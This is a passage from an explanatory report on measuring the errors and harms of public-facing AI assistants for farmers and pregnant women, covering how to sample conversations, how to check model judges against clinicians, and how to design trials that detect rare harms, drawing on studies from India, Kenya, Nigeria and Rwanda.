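In a hypothetical case, 2,000 farmers ask an assistant whether they qualify for a grant, and all agree to let the operator check what happened afterward. Six months later, the ministry matches the farmers to its application records.

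| | Assistant said "you qualify" | Assistant said "you don't qualify" |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and approved | 680 | 48 |
| Applied and rejected | 100 | 32 |
| Applied, no decision yet | 20 | 0 |
| No application found | 400 | 720 |
| Total | 1,200 | 800 |

The ministry has decided 860 applications, and its decision matches the assistant's answer in 712 of them, or 83%. That figure leaves out more than half of the farmers, including nearly all of those the assistant discouraged.

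Of the 80 farmers who applied even though the assistant told them they didn't qualify, 48 (60%) got the grant. Using that rate to estimate how many of the 720 who didn't apply also qualified gives 432, which is likely to be much too high. The farmers who ignored the assistant probably had good reason to think it was wrong.

To get a better estimate, an official can check a random sample of 100 of the 720 against the rules. If 15 qualify, about 108 of the 720 missed a grant they could have had, though with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 65 to 170. Even the low figure is higher than the 48 errors visible in the records.

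An official decision is evidence about the right answer, but it can be wrong, so someone also has to read the 100 rejections. Suppose 45 farmers broke a rule that the assistant should have checked, and 30 lacked a document that it hadn't mentioned. Those 75 rejections are due to the assistant's errors. In the other 25 cases, the land register had the wrong owner or the office made a mistake. Changing the assistant would not help those 25 farmers, who need an official to correct the record.

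Staff should phone a sample of the 400 people who were told they qualified but have no application on file. Some will have changed their minds. Others may have applied under a different phone number or spelling of their name, or paid a middleman who never sent the form.

Answers about the status of a claim are quicker to check. Agri Times' *Kailash Choudhary unveils AI chatbot for PM-KISAN scheme* says Kisan e-Mitra was designed to report application status, payment details and reasons for ineligibility. An operator of such a service can use ordinary software to compare each reply with the database entry as it stood when the reply was sent, and have staff read every mismatch.

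The operator keeps message text for six months, but eligibility decisions can take longer. The operator can delete the text on schedule and keep a short entry under the user's random code, with the scheme, the answer, the date and the version of the rules. The ministry can match these entries to official records itself and return only the results, so that the operator never holds the farmers' land or bank records.

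### Rules that change or differ by region

A correct answer can become outdated. IANS's *Centre launches portal to give farmers access to agri schemes* (2026) reports that India's agriculture minister, launching an upgraded farm portal in October 2026, warned officials that outdated information could undermine public trust. An assistant makes outdated information harder to notice, because a farmer who hears last year's deadline from it can't see the date on the source page.

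Each scheme should have one named person at the ministry who tells the operator about changes before they take effect. Every deadline and payment amount in the assistant's library should have an expiry date. After that date, the assistant should say that it can't confirm the deadline or amount and give the phone number of the office that can. When staff check an old answer, they should judge it by the rules in force on the day the assistant gave it.

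States and districts add their own schemes, documents and deadlines, so the assistant has to ask where the farmer's land is before it answers. The phone number doesn't reliably show this, because people move for work and keep their SIM cards. If the farmer doesn't say, the assistant should give only the national rules and say that local ones may differ. Testers should ask it the same question from several districts, especially on either side of a state border.

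When the assistant can't settle a problem, the user needs the name, phone number and office hours of an official who can change the decision, plus a deputy for when that official is away. India's Kisan Sarathi service routes farmers' questions to human experts who can see their earlier queries, according to the Press Information Bureau. That saves farmers from explaining everything again, but a crop expert may not be able to overturn a rejected claim. The operator should text the farmer a case number and check after ten days whether the official has acted.

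### Correcting answers people have already received

Fixing the assistant protects only the people who ask later, so staff also have to find everyone who already received the wrong answer. They should pull every conversation about the affected scheme from the affected region, between the date the rule changed and the date of the repair. A person should then check a sample of the conversations this search leaves out. Searching for the exact wording of the wrong answer won't work, because a language model phrases each reply differently.

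The correction should state the error plainly and tell the user what to do. For example, it could read: "CORRECTION: We gave you the wrong closing date for the seed grant. It is 30 June, not 31 July. Applying is free. Reply HELP and our staff will call you." In English, this fits in one SMS. For WhatsApp, the operator should get a general correction template approved in advance. On a shared phone, a correction about a sensitive subject should only ask the user to get in touch.

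If a correction is urgent and there is no sign that the user has read the text, the operator should phone them. It should also ask support agents and health workers to pass the correction on to the people they advised. The operator should report how many people it misinformed, how many it reached and how many still got the benefit. The number of messages sent is not enough, because if 150 of 600 messages never arrive and another 200 are read after the deadline, at most 250 people read the correction in time.

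By the time an error is found, some people will have lost money or a place in a scheme. Before launch, the operator and the ministry should agree that wrong advice from the official assistant is grounds for accepting a late application or reopening a rejected one. Applicants shouldn't have to prove what the assistant told them, since they may have heard it on a call or deleted the message. The operator can send the ministry a list of those affected, with their consent, and give each person a short letter to show at the office. It can also set aside a small fund to cover fees and the cost of wasted journeys, with someone outside the operator deciding disputed claims.

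## Reviewing a sample of conversations to estimate the rate of harm

Complaints, follow-up calls and official records help an operator find particular errors. To estimate how often the assistant gives dangerous replies, clinicians also have to read a random sample of its conversations, including ones nobody flagged or complained about.

Reviewers can't estimate the rate of harm from flagged conversations, because any emergency the assistant missed is in the unflagged ones. A clinician could read every flagged message for a year and still not know whether the assistant misses ten emergencies a month or a thousand. Reviewers can't estimate the rate from complaints either, because many users never notice an error.

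Many routine checks cannot be used to estimate the rate of harm. MATRI's team reviews live conversations every week, but filters them and removes duplicates first. Jha and colleagues use this review to find recurring faults and do not estimate a rate from it. An operator that wants a rate needs a separate sample, which software should draw at random from the complete log with repeated questions left in.

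### Weighting flagged and unflagged conversations

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and flags 5,000 of them. Clinicians read some of the flagged conversations and some of the unflagged ones, and count the serious failures in each group, such as a reply that tells a bleeding woman to rest.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the month | 5,000 | 95,000 |
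| Conversations read | 300 | 700 |
| Serious failures found | 12 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 4.0% | 0.29% |
| Estimated failures in the month | 200 | 271 |

The total is about 471 failures, or 0.47% of conversations. Dividing the 14 failures by the 1,000 conversations read would give 1.4%, which is three times too high because the clinicians read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation they read represents about 17 in the log, and each unflagged one about 136.

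The estimate of 271 is very uncertain because it is based on two cases. Its 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the sample, runs from roughly 33 to 980. The operator can be fairly sure that the assistant fails some unflagged users every month, but can't tell whether it fails more of them than of the flagged users.

If the clinicians had found no failures in the 700 conversations, there could still have been hundreds in the month. When a random sample contains no failures, the *rule of three* puts the highest plausible failure rate at three divided by the sample size. If the true rate were 3 in 700, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing 700 conversations without a failure. At that rate, 95,000 conversations would include about 407 failures a month, so the operator should report "0 to about 407" rather than "none".

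### What a larger or better-chosen sample buys

Reading four times as many conversations roughly halves the uncertainty. If clinicians read 2,800 unflagged conversations and found 8 failures, the estimate would still be 271 failures, but the interval would narrow to about 117 to 535. A sample of 700 measures the failure rate about as precisely in a service with a million conversations as in one with 95,000, so the sample doesn't need to grow with the service.

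Clinicians can get the same precision from fewer conversations by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose software can pick out 9,500 unflagged conversations that mention any symptom, and that 90% of the 271 failures are among them. Clinicians who read 350 conversations from this group and 350 from the other 85,500 would find about nine failures, compared with about two in 700 conversations drawn at random. After weighting the two groups by size, their estimate would be about as precise as one from 2,000 conversations drawn at random.

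The drawback is that they read fewer of the other conversations. If they found no failures in those 350, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 730 failures among the 85,500. After six months and 2,100 conversations without a failure, the limit would fall to about 120 a month, provided the service hadn't changed much.

Statisticians call each of these groups a *stratum*. Other useful strata are conversations with romanised messages, those in which the user soon wrote again, and those on which two models disagree. Poorly chosen strata waste reading time but don't bias the estimate, as long as clinicians read a random sample from every stratum and weight the results.

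### How clinicians should review a conversation

Two clinicians who speak the user's language should separately read the whole conversation in its original wording. They should first answer yes or no to whether the user could have come to serious harm or reached care too late if she had followed the advice. The operator calculates the rate from those answers.

An average quality score can't replace a count of the worst replies. In Jha and colleagues' tests, MATRI scored 1.12 on average for recognising emergencies, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. That could mean that 6% of replies got the worst score and the rest got the best, or that 12% got the middle score and none got the worst.

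The rest of the rubric (the written scoring guide) should help staff find the cause. MATRI's first rubric had four broad criteria, and many of the experts' comments fitted none of them. The second had 13 criteria, which overlapped. The third has eight, including one that rates the worst plausible harm from following the reply and another with a category for cases where the assistant should have refused or escalated but didn't.

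*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure tested in Rwanda for handling disagreements between reviewers. Senior doctors, in groups of two evaluators and a supervisor, assessed answers to community health workers' questions. The evaluators scored each answer separately on 11 five-point items, then met to discuss any item on which they differed by more than a point. They couldn't settle 18 of the 524 cases, and the researchers dropped those. An operator should instead send such cases to a senior clinician for a decision, because dropping the hardest cases could make the service look safer than it is.

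The percentage of conversations on which reviewers agree is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 7 of 700 conversations as serious failures, and they never choose the same one. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about zero. The operator should publish kappa along with the number of failures that both reviewers found.

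Even good reviewers often disagree. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of clinicians who scored answers from the Rwandan project. In Nepal, Sharma and colleagues measured 0.764 between two experts who judged whether 100 answers were accurate. Reviewers probably agree more easily when they rate accuracy on a three-way scale than when they score 11 five-point items. If agreement is low, the clinical lead should rewrite the definition of a serious failure with examples and have both reviewers reread the same conversations.

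Reading every reply can make a review worse. The Nepali project asked four experts to label more than 30,000 replies on 11 criteria. They had no time to check each other's work, and some labels were missing. They found 98 unsafe replies, but the paper gives the share as 0.74% in one place and 0.32% in another. Its definition of "unsafe" covered only replies that mishandled violence, abuse or mental health, so a reply that gave a wrong dose might not have counted. A smaller sample, read carefully by two people, would have given a more useful figure.

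Sampling also keeps the cost manageable. The Rwandan doctors earned $9.17 per assessment, so having two of them each read the same 1,000 conversations would cost about $18,300 a month. A tenth of that fee may be closer to the cost of routine work, and would bring the total to about $1,800. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at the lower fee, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

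### How MATRI's developers checked their model judge

A model judge can review every conversation for far less money, but this is useful only if its verdicts are reliable. Jha and colleagues used Gemini Pro to grade the answers that four versions of MATRI gave to 781 real questions. The versions differed in whether they included the guideline library and the triage step. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers, so the researchers chose another company's model as judge in case a model rates its own writing too highly.

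At first the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, for two reasons. It gave low scores to answers that expressed uncertainty and high scores to fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong when the advice differed from what the model had learned elsewhere.

The researchers then gave the judge the guideline passages that MATRI had retrieved and told it to check whether the passages supported each claim. They report that this brought the judge's assessments much closer to the experts', but they don't give a second percentage. However, if the library contains an outdated guideline, a judge that relies on it will probably approve the outdated advice.

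Three maternal-health experts later rated 59 ordinary informational answers. Eighteen answers had ratings from all three, 25 from two and 16 from one. The table shows a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| | Judge and experts | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Communication quality | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Fit with local language and culture | 0.34 | 0.37 |

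The judge looks better on another measure. Its correctness score was within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers, compared with 78% when each expert was measured against the others. Both results are possible if most answers are good, because a judge that gives nearly everything a good score will usually be close to the experts. But it will miss the few bad answers, and finding those is the main purpose of a review for harm.

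The comparison also covered only the three criteria in the table, because the experts and the judge used different rubrics, so it doesn't show whether the judge would detect a missed emergency.

### Model judges in African and South Asian languages

Researchers have seldom checked model judges in the languages these services use. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned model judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those 33 relied on a single judge.

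A model judge may recognise good writing in a language but miss false statements in it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with a native speaker of Igbo, a Nigerian language. The judge agreed with the speaker about the quality of the language but failed at assessing the accuracy of the answers. The questions were about culture, but a model judge could similarly miss a wrong medicine dose in a fluent reply.

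The Rwandan evidence is closer to the work of an assistant. Williams and colleagues compared five model judges with six clinicians on about 3,000 answers. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians' scores, but it matched them on only 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. Nearly every judge gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although local clinicians found some bias. Four of the five judges were further from the clinicians' scores when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, though the change was uncertain for one of the four. The most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer.

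Adding more judges helped only slightly. The best combination of models matched the clinicians on 5 of the 11 criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. In that study, models and people chose the better of two health answers in Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam. Agreement (kappa) was 0.445 between models but only 0.128 between models and people. If three models all rate an answer as safe, they may all have missed the same problem.

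Model judges do better when the question is narrow and has a checkable answer. In *Script Gap*, the judge had to decide only whether a triage model had understood a romanised message. It agreed with a person on 95% of Hindi messages and 75% of Nepali ones, but the sample had only 20 messages in each language. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), GPT-5.1 sorted parts of medical conversations into fixed categories, and its agreement with people was just above 0.8 in both Hindi and Telugu.

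The most favourable results come from a South African study, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), in which three models scored diagnoses for real hospital cases. The models' average scores were too low, but after a statistical adjustment they matched those of expert panels. The three models together rated 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses as much safer than the first panel had, compared with 16.7% for a second human panel. The second panel rescored only 30 diagnoses, so its figure is based on very few dangerous ones. The models also had the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as an answer key, which nobody has for a new message.

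All these judges are at least one model generation old, so an operator should test its own judge in each language. Until the judge passes, its safest use is to sort conversations into strata for sampling. Clinicians can then read a larger share of the conversations it marks as suspicious and a smaller random sample of the rest. With this design, the judge's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

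### Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

If a judge's errors are stable, the operator can measure them and correct the overall rate. The simplest method, described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is to subtract the judge's error on a labeled sample. Suppose a judge marks 8% of 10,000 answers as wrong. Clinicians label a random 200 of them and find 9 wrong, while the judge marks 17 of the same 200 as wrong. The judge's rate in this sample is 4 percentage points too high (8.5% instead of 4.5%), so the corrected rate for all 10,000 answers is 8% minus 4 points, or 4%.

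Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that treats the judge's two kinds of error separately:

**true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)**

Here recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks as right. If the judge marks 8% of answers as wrong, and clinicians' labels show a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. The judge's figure is double the true rate because it wrongly marks 5% of the right answers, which far outnumber the wrong ones.

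If the labelled set contains a larger share of wrong answers than live traffic does, the subtraction method can give a wrong estimate, but the formula still works provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. Recall and specificity are likely to differ between languages, so each language needs its own labels.

Neither method is much use for rare, serious failures. In the example, if the true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 4% to 2.7%. Across 95,000 conversations, that is a difference of more than 1,200 conversations, over four times the 271 serious failures estimated earlier. Lee and colleagues show that with a fairly weak judge, it can take about 200 human labels just to produce an interval ten percentage points wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software tool, sets a minimum of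 15 labels, but 15 random conversations would almost never include a serious failure. The correction is better suited to common faults, such as incomplete answers or replies in the wrong language. For serious failures, the operator should rely on the clinicians' sample.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody found

Some harm doesn't show up in transcripts, so the operator also needs to know how many incidents its other sources miss. Comparing two lists of confirmed incidents can give a rough answer. If follow-up calls find 40 incidents in a year, clinics report 30, and 10 appear on both lists, there are 60 different incidents across the two lists.

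The calls found 10 of the 30 incidents that clinics reported, or one-third. If they also found one-third of all incidents, the 40 they found imply a total of 120 (40 × 30 ÷ 10). A standard adjustment for small numbers gives about 115 (41 × 31 ÷ 11 − 1). Either way, the two sources together missed about as many incidents as they found. With only 10 incidents on both lists, the total could be from about 70 to 160.

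This works only if the sources are independent, meaning that incidents on one list are just as likely as other incidents to be on the second. Often they are more likely to be. A nurse on a follow-up call may send a woman to the clinic, which then reports her case. Women with working phones may also live closer to clinics. If such links raised the overlap from 10 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60, and the operator would think it had missed only 10 incidents.

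Links between the two sources can also raise the estimate. If staff stop calling women whose clinics have already reported an incident, the overlap might fall to 5 and the estimate would rise to 240. Poor matching also raises the estimate, because a woman listed under two phone numbers looks like two incidents.

The calculation also can't account for women who could never appear in either source, such as a woman who had no working phone and died at home. The most likely links between the sources make the overlap too large, so the operator should usually treat the result as a minimum. It should also compare the lists by name or code before anyone acts on them, and repeat the estimate for each district if there are enough cases.

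### When a monthly change deserves investigation

Staff should deal with any confirmed serious failure the same day, whatever the monthly count. They also need a separate rule to tell a real change in the rate from chance. If clinicians find an average of two failures a month in 700 unflagged conversations, they will find none in about one month in seven, and four or more about as often, even if the underlying rate stays the same.

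The table gives thresholds that chance alone would reach about 2% of the time. The last column shows how often each threshold would detect a true doubling of the failure rate.

| Sample | Failures normally found | Investigate at | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 at random, one month | 2 | 6 or more | 21% |
| 700 at random each month, three months together | 6 | 12 or more | 54% |
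| 700 at random each month, six months together | 12 | 20 or more | 82% |
| 350 that mention a symptom, one month | 9 | 16 or more | 71% |

A random sample of 700 would usually miss a doubling in the rate of harm during the first month. Reading 350 conversations that mention symptoms gives a much better early warning, and the operator should also check the three-month total.

The operator should set the normal level from at least six months of results and adjust it if clinicians read more or fewer conversations. It should also expect false alerts when it checks many groups. If each of 20 districts has a 2% chance of a false alert each month, there will be at least one false alert in about one month in three. Before changing the service, clinicians can read another 200 conversations from the district with the alert to see whether the rise is real.

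When a count crosses its threshold, staff should first check whether the reviewers, the rubric or the mix of languages changed. They can give the current reviewers 50 conversations from an earlier month, without showing them the old verdicts, and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. If the reviewers are as strict as before, staff should look for a new model version, prompt or guideline that took effect just before the rise.

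A fall in the number of failures found also needs checking. If clinicians who normally find two failures a month find none for three months, the probability that this is just luck is about 1 in 400. The assistant may have improved, or the reviewers may have grown tired. The clinical lead can find out by adding ten old conversations with known failures to the next month's reading and counting how many the reviewers catch.

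## Measuring the service's overall effect in trials

An operator can't tell from a failure rate, even an accurate one, whether people are better off with the service than without it. An assistant that misses some emergencies may still send many women to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and an assistant that answers well may make no difference.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't establish a service's effect. Richardson (2026) reports that tuberculosis patients in South Africa who enrolled with a WhatsApp chatbot had more successful treatment, but patients who enrol may be more organised or less ill to begin with. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the service.

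### Four questions that need different evidence

The Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder, worked with research partners to develop a framework that separates four questions. The table follows the current version, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026).

| Level | Question | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the system answer as intended? | Experts review its answers to 30 to 50 typical messages against a pass mark chosen beforehand |
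| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Counts of first-time and repeat users |
| 3. User | Do people think, feel or act differently? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, a check against an outside source, and at least one early warning of harm |
| 4. Impact | Are people better off? | A comparison group, enough people to measure the main outcomes, one fixed version or a few, and the cost |

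These minimums are too low for a service that handles emergencies. If an assistant passes all 50 test messages, its failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The early warning of harm appears only at the third level, so a trial could meet the fourth-level minimum without counting harms.

Success at one level of evaluation is weak evidence of success at the next. FarmerChat, a farm-advice assistant with about 1.6 million users, received 31% more questions after a telecom company waived data charges. About seven in ten users surveyed in Kenya said they had acted on its advice, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. But farmers can also act on bad advice, and FarmerChat's operator is now running randomised trials to find out whether the service benefits them.

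### Why more messages don't show that a service is safe

MATRI's randomised pilot answers only the second question. Jha and colleagues followed 14,961 users of the new assistant and 15,038 users of the older system for 14 days. Only 21% of those assigned the new assistant and 20% of those assigned the older system sent a substantive message. Averaged over everyone assigned, users of the new assistant sent 1.57 times as many messages, mainly because those who wrote sent more (5.3 each on average, compared with 3.6).

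Some of the extra messages were about health problems. For every 10,000 users, the new assistant received about 3,760 messages that described a specific symptom, and the older system received about 2,390. Either system could catch or miss an emergency in any of these messages. If both answered 1% of them dangerously, the new assistant would send about 38 dangerous replies per 10,000 users and the older system about 24. Some users may also have written again because the first answer didn't help.

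Jha and colleagues acknowledge that greater use doesn't establish that knowledge, behaviour or health has improved. Two ethics committees have approved a separate trial of MATRI.

### The PROMPTS trial in Kenya

The evidence on the third question is better for PROMPTS. Vatsa and colleagues randomly assigned 40 health facilities in eight counties either to invite pregnant women to join PROMPTS or to continue as usual. They recruited 6,139 women in late 2021 and surveyed them by phone near the end of pregnancy and seven to eight weeks after the birth. About 90% of eligible women completed each survey. In the PROMPTS group, 85% reported receiving pregnancy messages, compared with 9% in the comparison group, where women could still join on their own.

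The researchers combined the answers into six indices and measured the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how much women's scores vary. A gain of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

| Index | Gain | Example: usual care, then PROMPTS |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.08 | Correct answers about danger signs in pregnancy: 67%, 71% |
| Preparing for birth | 0.08 | Preparations made, such as buying insurance: 1.33, 1.49 |
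| Routine care | 0.07 | Had the recommended check-ups after birth: 41%, 48% |
| Newborn care | 0.09 | Baby always sleeps on its back at night: 3%, 5% |
| Content of check-ups after birth | 0.06 | Mother had a physical examination: 54%, 61% |
| Seeking care for danger signs | 0.04, not significant (p = 0.096) | Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy: 54%, 56% |

The first five gains are statistically significant after adjustment for differences among the women and among the facilities. Without that adjustment, only the gains in knowledge and newborn care are significant. Adjusting is a normal way to make an estimate more precise, and it hardly changed the estimates here, but the evidence for the other three gains is weaker.

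PROMPTS is meant partly to get women with danger signs to care quickly, but the trial offers little evidence that it does. The plausible effect on the index ranges from a slight fall to a gain of 0.08, so a small benefit is possible. One part of the index did improve. After the birth, 16% of women in the PROMPTS group sought care for a danger sign of their own, compared with 14% of the others. But their knowledge of those danger signs hadn't improved, which makes the gain harder to explain.

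The measure is also a poor test of whether the service catches emergencies, because its percentages are shares of all the women surveyed, including those who had no danger sign. They don't show how many women with a danger sign stayed at home, or how long the others waited.

Phone surveys also miss the worst outcomes. A woman who has died can't answer, and women who had lost a pregnancy or a baby could decline the interview or take a shorter one. That was humane, but it means a trial looking for serious harm also needs hospital records or home visits.

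This trial offers operators reasonable support for sending information and reminders, especially at Jacaranda's estimated cost of 74 cents a woman. A funder paying for a helpdesk or triage model to save women in emergencies should ask for separate evidence, because the trial doesn't prove that either one does.

The trial also predates the current language model, which may catch more emergencies than the old software or give kinds of wrong advice that standard replies couldn't contain.

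### Trials in which a clinician makes the decisions

Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly as aids for health workers. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who read the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that chance could explain. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

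*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda that measured patient outcomes directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death.

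Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The 23% is the fall in the odds of failure after adjusting for clinic and clinician, which was sensible because the groups were very unevenly spread across clinics. But the plausible range runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so "no detected difference" is a better summary.

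The paper's abstract calls the assistance "safe", but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. The discussion is more reliable on this point. There were 33 serious events, including six deaths, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. But researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other group, and a few serious events among those 90 could change the comparison.

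Reviews based only on written notes may overstate how much a language model improves care. In a study in Kano, Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and then revised it after feedback from a language model. Doctors at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. Health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones.

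The same could happen when clinicians read an assistant's conversations, since they see only what the user wrote. A fluent reply may look right to a reviewer who doesn't know that the user left out her most serious symptom.

None of these results transfers directly to an assistant that answers the public, because a woman reading its advice on WhatsApp at home has no clinician with her to overrule it. At Penda, an expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but the clinician seeing the patient could ignore that advice.

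Trials of services more like these are coming. *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (PATH, 2025) describes a test by PATH, a health non-profit, and Viamo of a free voice line on which Nigerian health workers can ask a language model questions. The AEA RCT Registry lists another trial, *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India* (2026). Published results are hard to find for either.

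*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that patients used directly, but its participants were 802 American adults and it did not measure clinical outcomes. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 270.

### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

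Suppose one woman in 1,000 comes to serious harm without the assistant, and the assistant raises this to two. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, each group needs 7.85 × 0.002995 ÷ 0.000001, or about 23,500 people.

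A trial that assigns whole clinics, as the PROMPTS trial did, needs more women than one that assigns women individually, because women at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. The number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of women per clinic and ICC, the *intracluster correlation*, measures how similar outcomes are within a clinic. Vatsa and colleagues assumed an ICC of 0.01 when they planned their trial. With that ICC and 150 women per clinic, the factor is 2.49.

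| Harm per 1,000 people, without and with the assistant | People per group | People per group if whole clinics are assigned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 430 | 1,100 |
| 10 and 20 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| 1 and 2 | 23,500 | 58,500 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 78,400 | 195,000 |

The ICC is often lower for very rare events. With an ICC of 0.001, the trial in the third row would need about 27,000 people per group instead of 58,500. Both figures are far larger than the PROMPTS trial's groups of about 3,000 women each. A trial of that size would have, on average, about three serious harms in one group and six in the other, and would detect the doubling less than one time in five. The AI Consult researchers considered extending their trial to measure serious events, but decided against it after calculations showed that they would need more than 100,000 patients.

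Low use greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. If an assistant were used as little as MATRI was in its pilot, and doubled the rate of harm only among those who wrote to it, the overall rate would rise from 1 to 1.21 per 1,000. A trial would need about 393,000 people in each group to detect that rise. Researchers can avoid most of this increase by assigning people to groups when they send their first question instead of when they enrol.

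Ruling out a large harm takes somewhat fewer people than detecting one. If the assistant adds no harm, a trial with about 15,700 people per group has an 80% chance of showing that it adds less than one serious case per 1,000. MATRI's pilot had almost that many, but it didn't measure harm.

Most operators will never run a trial large enough to measure deaths. They can instead measure something more common that leads to serious harm, such as the share of women with a danger sign who take more than a day to reach care. A few thousand such women could be enough. Several operators could also agree on definitions of serious harm and combine their results.

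### What a trial should add to measure harm

Before enrolling anyone, researchers should write down which harms they will count and how they will confirm them. They should take particular care with hospital admissions, which can result from good advice. The AI Consult trial counted an unplanned move to higher-level care as a treatment failure, which is reasonable for patients a clinician has just treated. But an assistant is supposed to send a bleeding woman to hospital, so the same definition would count correct referrals as failures. Better measures are how ill she was on arrival and how much time had passed since the first danger sign.

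Staff also have to look equally hard for harm in both groups. If they find cases by reading conversations, they will find more among the assistant's users, because the comparison group has no conversations to read. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, callers who did not know which group each patient was in phoned all patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors then judged each reported event from a summary that left out the patient's group.

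An independent safety board should see the results while the trial is running. In the AI Consult trial, the board held its first review after 1,000 patients, received reports of serious events within 48 hours and could recommend suspending the trial. The trial had no formal rules for stopping early based on how well the tool worked, because clinicians made the care decisions. An assistant that replies directly to the public lacks that protection, so its trial needs written stopping rules, above all for harm.

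One rule could pause enrolment in a language after any death that reviewers think the assistant's advice probably contributed to. Another could compare the number of serious harms in each group. If the groups are the same size and 12 of the first 15 serious harms occur among the assistant's users, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad less than 2% of the time. A board that checks every month will see more false alarms than one that checks once, so a statistician should set the limit for each review in advance. The board should need less evidence to stop for harm than to stop early and declare success.

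Results by language and phone type matter because the assistant can harm some users without this being visible in the average. The PROMPTS trial included only women with access to a phone, and 95% of them could read English or Swahili without difficulty. Its results may not apply to women who can't read. Detecting a doubling of rare harm in one language would take 23,500 people per group who use that language, so these comparisons will usually have to use more common outcomes.

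The software can also change during a trial, so the playbook recommends testing one fixed version or a small number of versions. But if staff discover that the assistant is giving dangerous advice, they should repair it at once, record the date and report results from before and after the repair.

Even a fixed version of the service may become unavailable. The AI Consult trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down about 18 months after the last patient enrolled. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests running one full trial, testing later changes with smaller experiments, and repeating the full trial once the service has changed enough. For a health assistant, changing the model that generates emergency replies is probably enough to justify a new trial.

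### Is it fair to have a comparison group?

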